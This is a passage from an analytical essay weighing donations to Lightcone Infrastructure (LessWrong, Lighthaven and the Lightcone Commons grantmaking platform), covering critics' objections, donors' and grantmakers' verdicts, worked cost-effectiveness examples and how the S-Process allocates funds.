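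Harm lowers v in the break-even condition. A grant for average research in the same field has the same problem, so harm doesn't necessarily favour other uses of the money. If a and v fall together, the threshold stays the same. If the donor is confident that the alternative does no harm, as with a campaign for a law they have studied closely, the threshold rises tenfold in this example. If the harm exceeds the good, making the whole field more productive is worse than doing nothing.

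### Sam Altman at Lighthaven

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once spoke at an event at Lighthaven. Mikhail Samin, who had earlier donated to Lightcone in thanks for the venue, published an objection in late 2025. According to Samin, Habryka said when asked that Lightcone would be willing to rent Lighthaven to AI companies even for recruiting people to make AI more capable, perhaps at a higher price as a kind of tax.

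Samin argues that donors didn't expect Lighthaven to be open to anyone who pays. Its website says that the venue exists to improve humanity's long-term trajectory, and some of his friends regretted their donations when they heard about the policy. He wouldn't donate to a good commercial hotel that happened to host an effective altruism conference, and he thinks Lighthaven under this policy is much the same.

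The proposed tax has some merit, because a high enough price would leave the company no better off than at a hotel. Suppose an event costs Lightcone $50,000 to host and the company would pay up to $100,000 before preferring a hotel. At Lightcone's usual midpoint price of $75,000, the company gains $25,000 from using Lighthaven. At $100,000 it gains nothing over the hotel, and Lightcone has $50,000 to spend on its own projects. But Lightcone has to guess the company's limit, which could be very high for a company as rich as OpenAI. It is also hard to set a price that accounts for the respectability an AI company gains by appearing at a venue built for people worried about AI.

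If OpenAI could hold an equally good recruiting event at a hotel, renting Lighthaven to it does little harm. But a charity could presumably use a hotel too, in which case Lighthaven does it little good. If Lighthaven is a much better place than a hotel to start useful conversations, it would also be a better place to start harmful ones, so someone who thinks the venue is irreplaceable has more reason to care who uses it.

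#### Trusting whoever runs the forum

Samin also complains about Habryka himself. Samin says he told Habryka about another group's plans so that the two could coordinate, and afterwards asked him not to use the information for anything else. Habryka replied a week later that he wouldn't make it public but would take it into account in his own plans. He said people could ask for confidentiality in advance, and that he would usually refuse. Samin saw this as a breach of the trust that allies need. Habryka thinks agreeing to use information only for other people's benefit is close to corruption.

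Several readers found the complaint hard to judge because Samin doesn't name the group or describe its plans. The complaint also raises a more general worry about shared services. Samin reports that a friend feared Habryka could read private messages on LessWrong, and he asks Lightcone to promise not to read them without a reason such as suspected spam. He offers no evidence that Lightcone has abused its access. But everyone who uses a central forum depends on the same few administrators, so untrustworthy administrators would affect more people than an untrustworthy blogger would.

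A central forum is also easier to pressure than separate blogs, because people who want posts removed can go to one moderator instead of persuading each author. Habryka wrote in 2022 that several influential people had recently asked him to delete posts and comments or threaten their authors, including over discussions of whether OpenAI took alignment seriously. None of them had first argued against the posts in public. He found the requests stressful and considered the discussions harmless, but the next moderator might be more willing to comply.

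### Who carries the message

Kokotajlo worries that even a well-run forum could do harm by associating AI risk with people who aren't taken seriously. He wouldn't be surprised if the future depended mainly on whether powerful people take the danger seriously when advanced AI is close, and if that depended mainly on who was warning them. They might listen to eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but dismiss "nerdy weirdos like many of us here". If LessWrong has tied AI risk to the second group, the damage might outweigh all its good work, in which case it would have been better if the site had never existed.

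He also thinks the effect could run in the other direction. The eminent scientists may have come across the arguments through LessWrong, directly or second-hand, or good arguments may matter more than who makes them. Since he can't tell which effect will be larger, he gives more weight to Lightcone's direct effects and its honesty. He and his wife donated $10,000. He has a conflict of interest, since Lightcone was helping his organisation with its website.

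Some evidence suggests that ideas from LessWrong can spread without being associated with the site's reputation. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety, said that people he met in China wanted to discuss risks very similar to those in a typical LessWrong or EA Forum post, though he didn't know how much of this was causal. Even if the ideas came from LessWrong, they might have spread sooner from a more conventional source.

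Habryka has almost the opposite worry. He fears that by making LessWrong look more respectable, he made people feel less able to discuss some ideas there, including some of the best plans for avoiding extinction, such as slowing AI down. Lightcone can't fully satisfy both him and Kokotajlo, because making the site more respectable might ease Kokotajlo's worry but deepen Habryka's.

### Groupthink

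Czynski also blames LessWrong's design for groupthink, particularly its weighted votes and the power of some authors to moderate comments on their own posts. Czynski believes people tend to mistake real dissent for rudeness, so a site that insists on politeness will drive dissenters away. As an example, Czynski says the moderators censured a user called Said for disagreeing stubbornly to the point of rudeness.

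The commenter who defended LessWrong's discussions conceded that the risk of groupthink was pretty high, but replied that people there often engage in depth with those who disagree with them, and that arguments rarely get far once the participants are annoyed. Habryka, apparently answering a similar complaint in 2023, said he thought weighted voting had helped on average.

LessWrong's record gives some support to each side. Lightcone points out that the site's users took an early interest in AI, COVID-19 and prediction markets. But Habryka's own list of the community's worst predictions includes thinking that neural networks (the technology behind today's AI) weren't promising and that people should solve alignment instead of trying to delay superintelligence. If he is right that the second was a mistake, a shared forum may have helped spread it through the whole field. Both lists come from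 memory, and neither shows whether people on scattered blogs would have judged better.

Each year, LessWrong users review posts that are at least a year old and vote on which have held up. An outsider could use this data to check whether posts that challenged the majority view did better in the review than other posts with similar original scores. If they regularly did, the site was undervaluing dissent when the posts were first scored. The reviewers mostly belong to the same community, though, so the test would miss any error they still share.

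A shared building can also encourage conformity. Many people in AI alignment told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social scene and had better ideas after getting some distance from it. He blamed an unclear but high-stakes status hierarchy, and feared that the Lightcone Offices had strengthened it. Under social pressure, he had kept out some interesting people who were slightly awkward, which he later thought was probably a terrible mistake. He didn't know whether the people who left Berkeley produced better work. If they did, a shared space makes some researchers' work worse, and they would be better off in a cheap hotel an hour away.

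## What grantmakers and donors concluded, and the value of the next dollar

A donor who can't settle the question with surveys, traffic data or experiments can ask people who know the field. Grantmakers have read Lightcone's budgets and questioned its staff, and many of its private donors have used LessWrong for years, so their opinions reflect information that no dataset records. But many of these people are friends with Oliver Habryka, and they read one another's writing and influence one another.

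### Eli Rose's assessment

Eli Rose, who worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote in a comment on Lightcone's appeal for 2025 that he thinks LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have been "strongly positive" for bringing skilled people and knowledge into AI safety. He expects this to continue at least into the medium term. His praise is more credible because he said he felt no debt to either site and had felt less in tune with Lightcone's culture than some other commenters.

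He relied partly on his employer's surveys, where enough respondents had mentioned LessWrong that he wasn't seriously worried the result was due to chance. He also appealed to common sense, since LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are the main places on the public internet where people discuss AI safety research in depth, and he increasingly saw mainstream news articles link to them. He accepted that someone could reasonably want those discussions to happen on another platform.

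Rose was much less sure about the value of the next dollar, because users write most of LessWrong's content. He guessed that returns diminish 3 to 10 times more steeply than for many other grantees, but called this "a very made-up number".

Suppose that for a typical grantee, the value of the next dollar falls by 5% whenever the budget grows by 10%. Each dollar of a gift that expands the budget by 20% is then worth, on average, 95% as much as the first extra dollar. If returns fall three times as steeply, the average is 85%, and if ten times as steeply, it is 50%. Rose's range therefore runs from a modest discount to a halving of the average value per dollar.

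A donor also can't tell from the curve's steepness where Lightcone is on it. The next dollar may be very valuable to an organisation that is short of money, even if the value drops quickly after that. Rose mentioned that Lightcone had little slack and its staff had taken large pay cuts. He also doubted some of the projects on its wish list, but thought careful interface design can improve online discussion. He said these considerations pointed in various directions and didn't try to add them up.

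### Why Open Philanthropy stopped

Good Ventures decided to leave this area before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give. Rose says he isn't sure what Open Philanthropy would have decided. Lightcone blames political and reputational constraints, and says that Coefficient Giving still seems to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to Lightcone.

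The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff considered LessWrong a poor use of money, but they hadn't agreed to renew the grant either. Lightcone says staff at Coefficient Giving think it is likely to be highly cost-effective. Rose's public comment supports only part of that, because he had no strong view on Lightcone's projects other than the forums. Those projects include Lighthaven, which accounts for most of Lightcone's spending. Open Philanthropy may have reached some judgement about Lightcone's other work, because it made its "exit grant" for that work in 2023, before Good Ventures left.

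A foundation that also funds policy work may have good reason to worry about its reputation, but a private individual who gives $5,000 mostly doesn't. If reputation is the only obstacle, private donors can pay for projects that institutions want to see funded but can't fund.

Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures, has since returned to the area in a limited way. In July 2026, Lightcone Commons listed him as a tentative funder of its first round, with about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Lightcone would receive $150,000 of the $5 million at the standard 3% platform fee. But he would be paying for a grantmaking service, and could send every grant to other recipients.

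### A gift that might be decisive

Habryka argues that donors should consider the value of having a LessWrong team and Lighthaven at all, rather than the value of Lightcone's next website feature. In late 2024 he described the fundraiser's payoff as "quite spiky", because Lightcone would go bankrupt without enough money. This persuaded at least one reader, who gave $5,000 mainly because Lightcone might miss its first fundraising goal.

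The value of such a gift depends on how likely it is to determine whether the organization survives. Suppose Lightcone closes if it raises less than $1.4 million, and a donor is considering a gift of $100,000. She thinks the other donors' total is equally likely to be any amount between $0.9 million and $2.4 million. She values a year of Lightcone's survival as much as $3 million of average AI safety grants, after subtracting what substitutes would provide and what the other donors' money could do elsewhere. She values extra projects at Lightcone half as much per dollar as average grants.

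| Other donors give | Chance | Value of her gift if nobody rescues Lightcone | Value if a rescue is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $1.3 million | 4 in 15 | $0 | $80,000 |
| $1.3 million to $1.4 million | 1 in 15 | $3 million | $680,000 |
| More than $1.4 million | 10 in 15 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Average | | $233,000 | $100,000 |

If no other funder would cover a shortfall, her gift is worth more than twice as much as an average grant, although two times out of three it only pays for extra projects. The last column shows what happens if another funder would cover any shortfall. Her gift then saves that funder $100,000, which goes to average grants, so the advantage disappears. This is a realistic possibility, since two funders gave Lightcone more money in mid-2025 after its appeal had fallen short.

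The donor can learn more by waiting. If the fundraising counter stands at $1.35 million on the last day, her gift seems to be worth $3 million. But other donors can see the same counter, and one of them might give the last $50,000.

A donor can avoid paying for a closure by pledging to give only if Lightcone reaches its minimum. Jaan Tallinn did something similar on a larger scale when he offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other funders provided $10 million. The other tentative pledges came to about $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz's, they would have come to $9.3 million, and a donor with another $700,000 could have unlocked Tallinn's whole contribution. Tallinn's $10 million would have been new money only if he would not otherwise have given it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

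### How much is enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that money beyond the roughly $3 million Lightcone needed for 2025, which included two years of interest on Lighthaven, is probably worse than some other opportunities. Without the extra interest payment, the equivalent is about $2 million, which is also what Lightcone says it needs for business as usual. A donor who agrees with him would give to help Lightcone reach $2 million, but not to help it get from there to its $3 million target.

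Greenblatt gave Lightcone $3,000. He chose an amount that would leave it reasonably well funded if all LessWrong users followed the same policy. He asked readers to take his gift only as a sign that Lightcone was a "pretty good donation opportunity" and that users should cooperate to support it.

Mowshowitz is far more enthusiastic, and ranked Lightcone first among all the charities he considered, with high confidence. He thinks it could spend more than ten times its roughly $3 million a year with excellent returns. He would like it to pay off the mortgage, buy neighbouring buildings and eventually open more venues. He is 70% confident that people will one day talk about Lighthaven as they talk about Bell Labs or the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

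He also declares his conflicts of interest. He sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, formerly Lightcone's parent organisation, his writing appears on LessWrong, and he has known everyone involved for a long time. His best-supported claim is that losing LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Lighthaven would be a serious mistake. He gives much less evidence for the claim about spending ten times as much, which Rose or Greenblatt could reject while still agreeing with the first.

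Other published verdicts are less favourable. Dickens prefers policy work, and Mikhail Samin recommends against giving to Lightcone because he doesn't trust how it uses its resources.

### Features, salaries and prices

One researcher who uses LessWrong daily called it a clear success but was unsure whether additional funding for it would be well spent. The researcher thought the interface was getting busier and doubted that readers wanted a writing tool based on language models. Expanding Lighthaven seemed to the researcher a better use of money. After a reply from Habryka and a look at older versions of the site, the researcher became more optimistic about further development.

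The donor who gave $5,000 to help Lightcone reach its first goal also argued with Habryka about web design, saying that websites succeed because of their culture and moderation, and that LessWrong needs better posts. Habryka replied that design affects what people write. For example, short informal posts became popular only in 2023, after the EA Forum's team helped find a way to make them visible without making them seem important. He added that most of LessWrong's traffic goes to posts that are more than a year old. The site has about 100,000 posts, so readers depend on its software to find the good ones.

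Short posts are good evidence that a feature can matter, but little evidence of whether the next one will. Habryka finds the new front-page feed "kind of janky". In late 2024 his team spent about two months exploring language-model tools for the site and concluded that anything great would take a huge amount of work and might be obsolete within a year. Because models have improved since then, he now puts such tools at the top of the list for extra money, so donations beyond $2 million would partly fund another attempt at building them.

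A different critic suggested halving salaries, which averaged about $230,000 for six people. That would save about $700,000 a year. Lightcone says it pays roughly 70% of what its staff could earn in industry, which implies they could earn about $330,000 elsewhere. Halving their pay would reduce it to 35% of that, and some would presumably leave. Even if they all stayed, the total cost of the work would be the same, because the staff would give up the income that donors saved.

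The same critic thought Lighthaven should charge regular clients nearly the most they would pay, because those clients would lose the whole benefit if it closed. On the estimates given earlier, clients in 2025 received about $1 million more in value than they paid for, and the venue lost about $400,000. Lightcone could in principle cover that loss by raising prices, but when clients are charities, their own donors would be paying the increase.

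Several people want to fund one part of Lightcone without the rest. Czynski, who would recommend Lighthaven but doubts LessWrong, asked Lightcone to split into two or three organisations. Earmarking a gift wouldn't by itself keep it from supporting the other parts. If a donor gives $100,000 for Lighthaven and Lightcone then moves $100,000 of unrestricted money from Lighthaven to LessWrong, the gift has in effect funded LessWrong.

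### Thirteen endorsements

Lightcone names 13 well-informed people who have given it money or strongly recommended it. They include Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and, despite his caveats, Greenblatt. Three of the 13 were confirmed evaluators for the first round of Lightcone Commons, and Habryka had listed another four as people he hoped to recruit.

A simple formula shows how much this overlap could matter. If n people's errors are equally large, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average opinion is as reliable as that of this many independent people:

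n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of the 13 people on the list have a correlation of 0.5, their judgments provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones (13/7). Nobody has measured the correlation, but people who share a forum, friends and many beliefs about AI probably make some of the same mistakes. The list also leaves out everyone who looked at Lightcone and decided to give elsewhere.

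People often give to Lightcone out of gratitude as well as a judgement of its worth. One donor concluded that LessWrong deserved much of the credit for their move from academic mathematics to AI safety, and so for much of their income. That is a good reason to repay the site, but it isn't evidence of what the next dollar will do. An alignment researcher who has worked full-time since 2021 gave Lightcone their entire budget for reducing existential risk that year, and said that without the two forums, progress would have been a fraction of what it was. This gift is closer to a judgement of cost-effectiveness, because the money could have gone to any other group working on the same problem.

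A third donor gave about two weeks' pay and considered justifying it as payment for higher productivity, but admitted they couldn't make that argument "with a straight face" because they had spent far more than two weeks of the year on community events, to the detriment of work and home life. They gave because they believed the community was on to something important.

Some regrantors, who give away money that donors have entrusted to them, have reached similar conclusions. Four of them gave Lightcone $135,000 of the $238,000 it raised on Manifund. Regrantors have to choose between many projects, so their gifts are better evidence than thanks from users, but the sums are small next to Lightcone's budget.

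### Is the forum's role shrinking?

Kokotajlo expects LessWrong to matter less in future. He compared its past effects to large drops in an eye-dropper and its present ones to large drops in a bucket, but he still considers Lightcone one of the best places to give.

The two views are compatible. Suppose 1,000 people used to discuss AI risk seriously and LessWrong improved the thinking of 300 of them, or 30%. If 100,000 people now discuss it seriously and LessWrong improves the thinking of 3,000, its share has fallen to 3%, but it helps ten times as many people. Whether the forum's effect has grown depends on how much influence those 3,000 have compared with the original 300.

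Habryka doesn't expect LessWrong's current influence on how people think about AI to last through the coming decade. He expects ideas that spread easily to crowd out better ones as more money comes to depend on AI. If he is right, a donor should value the forum's next few years more than its long-term future.

### Cheaper projects and cheaper cities

Lightcone is an expensive example of infrastructure. An organiser of AI Safety Camp has argued that the most cost-effective projects are online services that let a small team reach any number of people. The camp's ninth edition, for example, had two organisers and 133 participants. Another example is Alignment Ecosystem Development, a mostly volunteer group that maintains online directories of courses, events and other resources. The organiser said that the group most needed publicity and money, and that a few paid workers would make its services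 more reliable.

This ranking is a guess, made without calculations by someone whose own project is on the list. The general argument also applies to LessWrong, which serves many readers with a small staff. But the first paid employee at a volunteer group may well achieve more than the seventh at Lightcone. A $100,000 donation to pay one salary could determine whether anyone keeps a useful directory up to date, while the same donation would be 5% of what Lightcone needs from donors in an ordinary year.

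The organiser's second choice was shared living and working space outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Such hubs would probably be less cost-effective than websites but could absorb more funding. Suppose a hub costs $200,000 a year and ten researchers can each live there on $40,000 a year less than they would need in Berkeley. Together they save $400,000, which leaves the field a net gain of $200,000. If each does work worth $200,000 a year and distance from Berkeley makes that work 10% less valuable, the gain disappears. For any who could never have afforded to move to Berkeley, the hub should be compared with working alone at home, and it looks much better.

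### How the S-Process splits the money

Lightcone Commons explains that investors want to be the first to fund a promising company, while charitable funders want to be last, so that somebody else pays for the projects everyone likes. Lightcone's grantmaking software addresses this problem, which Lightcone's own fundraising illustrates.

In the S-Process, evaluators take turns giving to whatever they still value most. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that the S stands for "simulation", because funders can see what would happen if they relied on different evaluators.

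Suppose Asha and Luis each have $100,000, and a forum and a policy group have applied for funding. The table shows how much each donor values a dollar at each level of funding.

| The next money would be | Asha's value per dollar | Luis's value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| The forum's first $50,000 | 10 | 8 |
| The forum's second $50,000 | 6 | 3 |
| The forum's third $50,000 | 2 | 1 |
| The policy group's first $50,000 | 5 | 7 |
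| The policy group's second $50,000 | 4 | 6 |

They take turns giving $50,000. Asha goes first and chooses the forum, which she values at 10. Luis also wanted to fund the forum, but it already has its first $50,000, and he values the next $50,000 at only 3. He chooses the policy group instead, which he values at 7. Asha and Luis then each give another $50,000 to the same applicant as before, so the forum and the policy group end up with $100,000 each.

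If Luis goes first, each applicant still gets $100,000, but he pays for half of the forum's grant. Lightcone Commons keeps the order from affecting who pays by having funders split the cost of anything they both want, in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round.

| | Asha pays the forum | Luis pays the forum | Asha pays the policy group | Luis pays the policy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
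| Asha goes first | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Luis goes first | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| They split the bill | $75,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |

In the last row, Asha and Luis jointly fund the forum's first $50,000 because both rank it highest. Asha pays for the second $50,000 alone. If they took turns giving smaller amounts, the result would be nearly the same, since they would alternate until the forum had its first $50,000.

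In the same example, a recusal can also shrink a grant even if neither funder thinks less of the grantee. Suppose Asha can't recommend the forum because she is friends with its staff, so she gives all her money to the policy group. Luis still pays for the forum's first $50,000 but prefers to give the rest of his money to the policy group. The forum's grant falls by half.

About half the evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund usually have to recuse themselves from evaluating Lightcone. The rule prevents favours to friends, but it also excludes people who know the organisation well, and effectively treats each recusal as a recommendation to give nothing. The fund could instead scale up the recommendations of the remaining evaluators. That would stop penalising organisations with many friends among the evaluators, but it would give a lot of power to the few without ties.

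#### Is a 20% improvement plausible?

Lightcone's claim that the S-Process made more than $100 million of grants at least 20% to 30% more cost-effective rests only on its own judgement. The software could plausibly help by letting one enthusiastic evaluator fund an unusual project that a committee would have rejected, and by reducing the time funders spend waiting for one another. But Tallinn's evaluators might have chosen most of the same projects with a spreadsheet and a few phone calls.

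The improvement needed to cover the costs is much smaller. Lightcone once used the software in its own programme, Lightspeed Grants. It paid five evaluators $20,000 each and spent about eight months of staff time on the round, which adds roughly $155,000 at Lightcone's average cost per person. The total of about $255,000 would be about 5% of $5 million in grants, and Lightcone Commons also charges 5%. If the process improves grants by 20%, funders gain four times what they pay for it.

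Evaluators' time may now be a bigger problem than the software. Mowshowitz reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators had more than 200 applications in 2026 after an initial filter, and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, or nine minutes per application. He spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and says the process was "clearly breaking down". He still thought the opportunities were much better than before and would gladly have given his choices vastly more money.

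### The first round of Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opened in July 2026 to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Its evaluators don't have to consider every application. By November, it had decided its first round of grants and published a report on them. It is far too early to know what the projects achieved, and a list of grants can't show what the funders would have chosen without the platform.

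Tentative pledges in July totaled about $24 million, more than the $20 million Lightcone expected. About $19 million came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, who were all giving already, so most of the round's benefit has to come from directing existing money to better projects. The other $5 million or so came mainly from two anonymous donors, who may or may not have been new to the field.

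Habryka runs Lightcone, which owns the platform. He is also one of the platform's evaluators and helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund. That fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which is a Lightcone programme, each planned to contribute about $2 million. Lightcone's staff rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it, and one commenter asked how much these ratings would affect which applications got funded.

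Funders have some protection because they can see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit anything, bring their own evaluators, and leave if they don't like the result. These safeguards work best for funders with time to use them. Lightcone Commons suggests about 10 hours for a funder who wants to choose an evaluator to trust, and 50 for one who wants to choose projects personally. On $100,000 of grants, the evaluator's 2% fee is $2,000, so a funder who defers to an evaluator pays $50 for each of the 40 hours saved.

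That fee also gives evaluators a reason to attract as much money as possible. Lightcone says many of the best grants are small, but an evaluator who recommends a $10,000 grant earns only $200, which may not cover an hour of careful checking. An evaluator who impresses funders earns more straight away, though nobody will know for years whether the grants were good.

Other organisations can build on the platform. For example, Lightcone Commons has a page called *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, for a fund sponsored by the non-profit Ought. Applications made there also enter the platform's ordinary round, so applicants reach more potential funders without writing the same proposal twice.

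The platform could reduce Lightcone's own need for donations. Lightcone plans a round every three months. Four rounds of $20 million each would bring in $2.4 million a year at a 3% fee, which is more than Lightcone needs from donors in an ordinary year. The real surplus will be lower, because staff have to screen applications and send out the money, and large funders pay reduced fees. But if even half of the $2.4 million were left, Lightcone's need for donations would fall by more than half.

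### Money from AI company employees

In late 2025 Habryka predicted that Anthropic employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 and more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2027. He assumed that the company would go public at a valuation of about $300 billion, which he thought 35% likely to happen in 2026, and that it would match some employees' gifts three to one. He expected only about half of the money to be distributed, because new programmes take time to set up. By July 2026, Mowshowitz expected money soon from employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

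Half of $5 billion is almost six times the $440 million that three large funders gave or committed to AI safety and related work in 2025. Much of it would go to other causes. But if the field's spending rose to $2 billion a year, a $2 million forum would need to make the field only 0.1% more productive to be as cost-effective as average work, which is equivalent to 2.4 minutes of a 40-hour week. This assumes that the forum would serve newcomers as well as it serves people now.

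The alternatives would probably get worse too, because once donors have funded the best research and policy proposals, the next grant goes to a weaker one. This again favours infrastructure. But in a richer field, a few wealthy employees could cover Lightcone's whole budget, and anyone else's gift would then mostly save those employees money.

This makes timing important. One commenter on the appeal for 2026 thought it would be sad for Lightcone to close just before help arrived. Suppose it needs $2 million to survive another year, and there is an even chance that new donors will then support it for three years. If each of those years is worth $1 million more than it costs, surviving is worth an expected $1.5 million on top of the first year's benefits. That added value disappears if the new donors could easily rebuild what had closed. They could buy another building, but they might not be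 able to bring the forum's writers back together.

The same commenter suggested that, if help doesn't come, people could work out how to create a good AI safety forum that Coefficient Giving would fund. This would test whether the obstacle to funding is Lightcone or forums in general. A forum backed by a large institution might be more secure, but the people running it might be less willing to host criticism of that institution or its grantees.

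Some kinds of infrastructure would benefit more than others. Lighthaven has a fixed amount of space, so richer clients would mainly allow it to raise prices and rely less on donations. Grantmaking services would gain the most, because there would be much more money to allocate and no quick way to train more evaluators. Mowshowitz fears that by default, busy new donors will choose safe, well-known charities, rely on cautious institutions, fall for people who flatter them, or leave the money unspent. If a platform made $1 billion of grants 2% better, the improvement would be worth $20 million, or ten years of ordinary donations to Lightcone.

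Habryka says that Lightcone's "relatively adversarial stance" towards the AI companies makes it a poor fit for distributing all of their employees' wealth, but he saw nobody else preparing to do it well. Donors who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI would have a financial interest in how the field treats those companies. If they provided most of Lightcone's income, LessWrong's moderators would be deciding what people may say about companies in which their main donors own shares.
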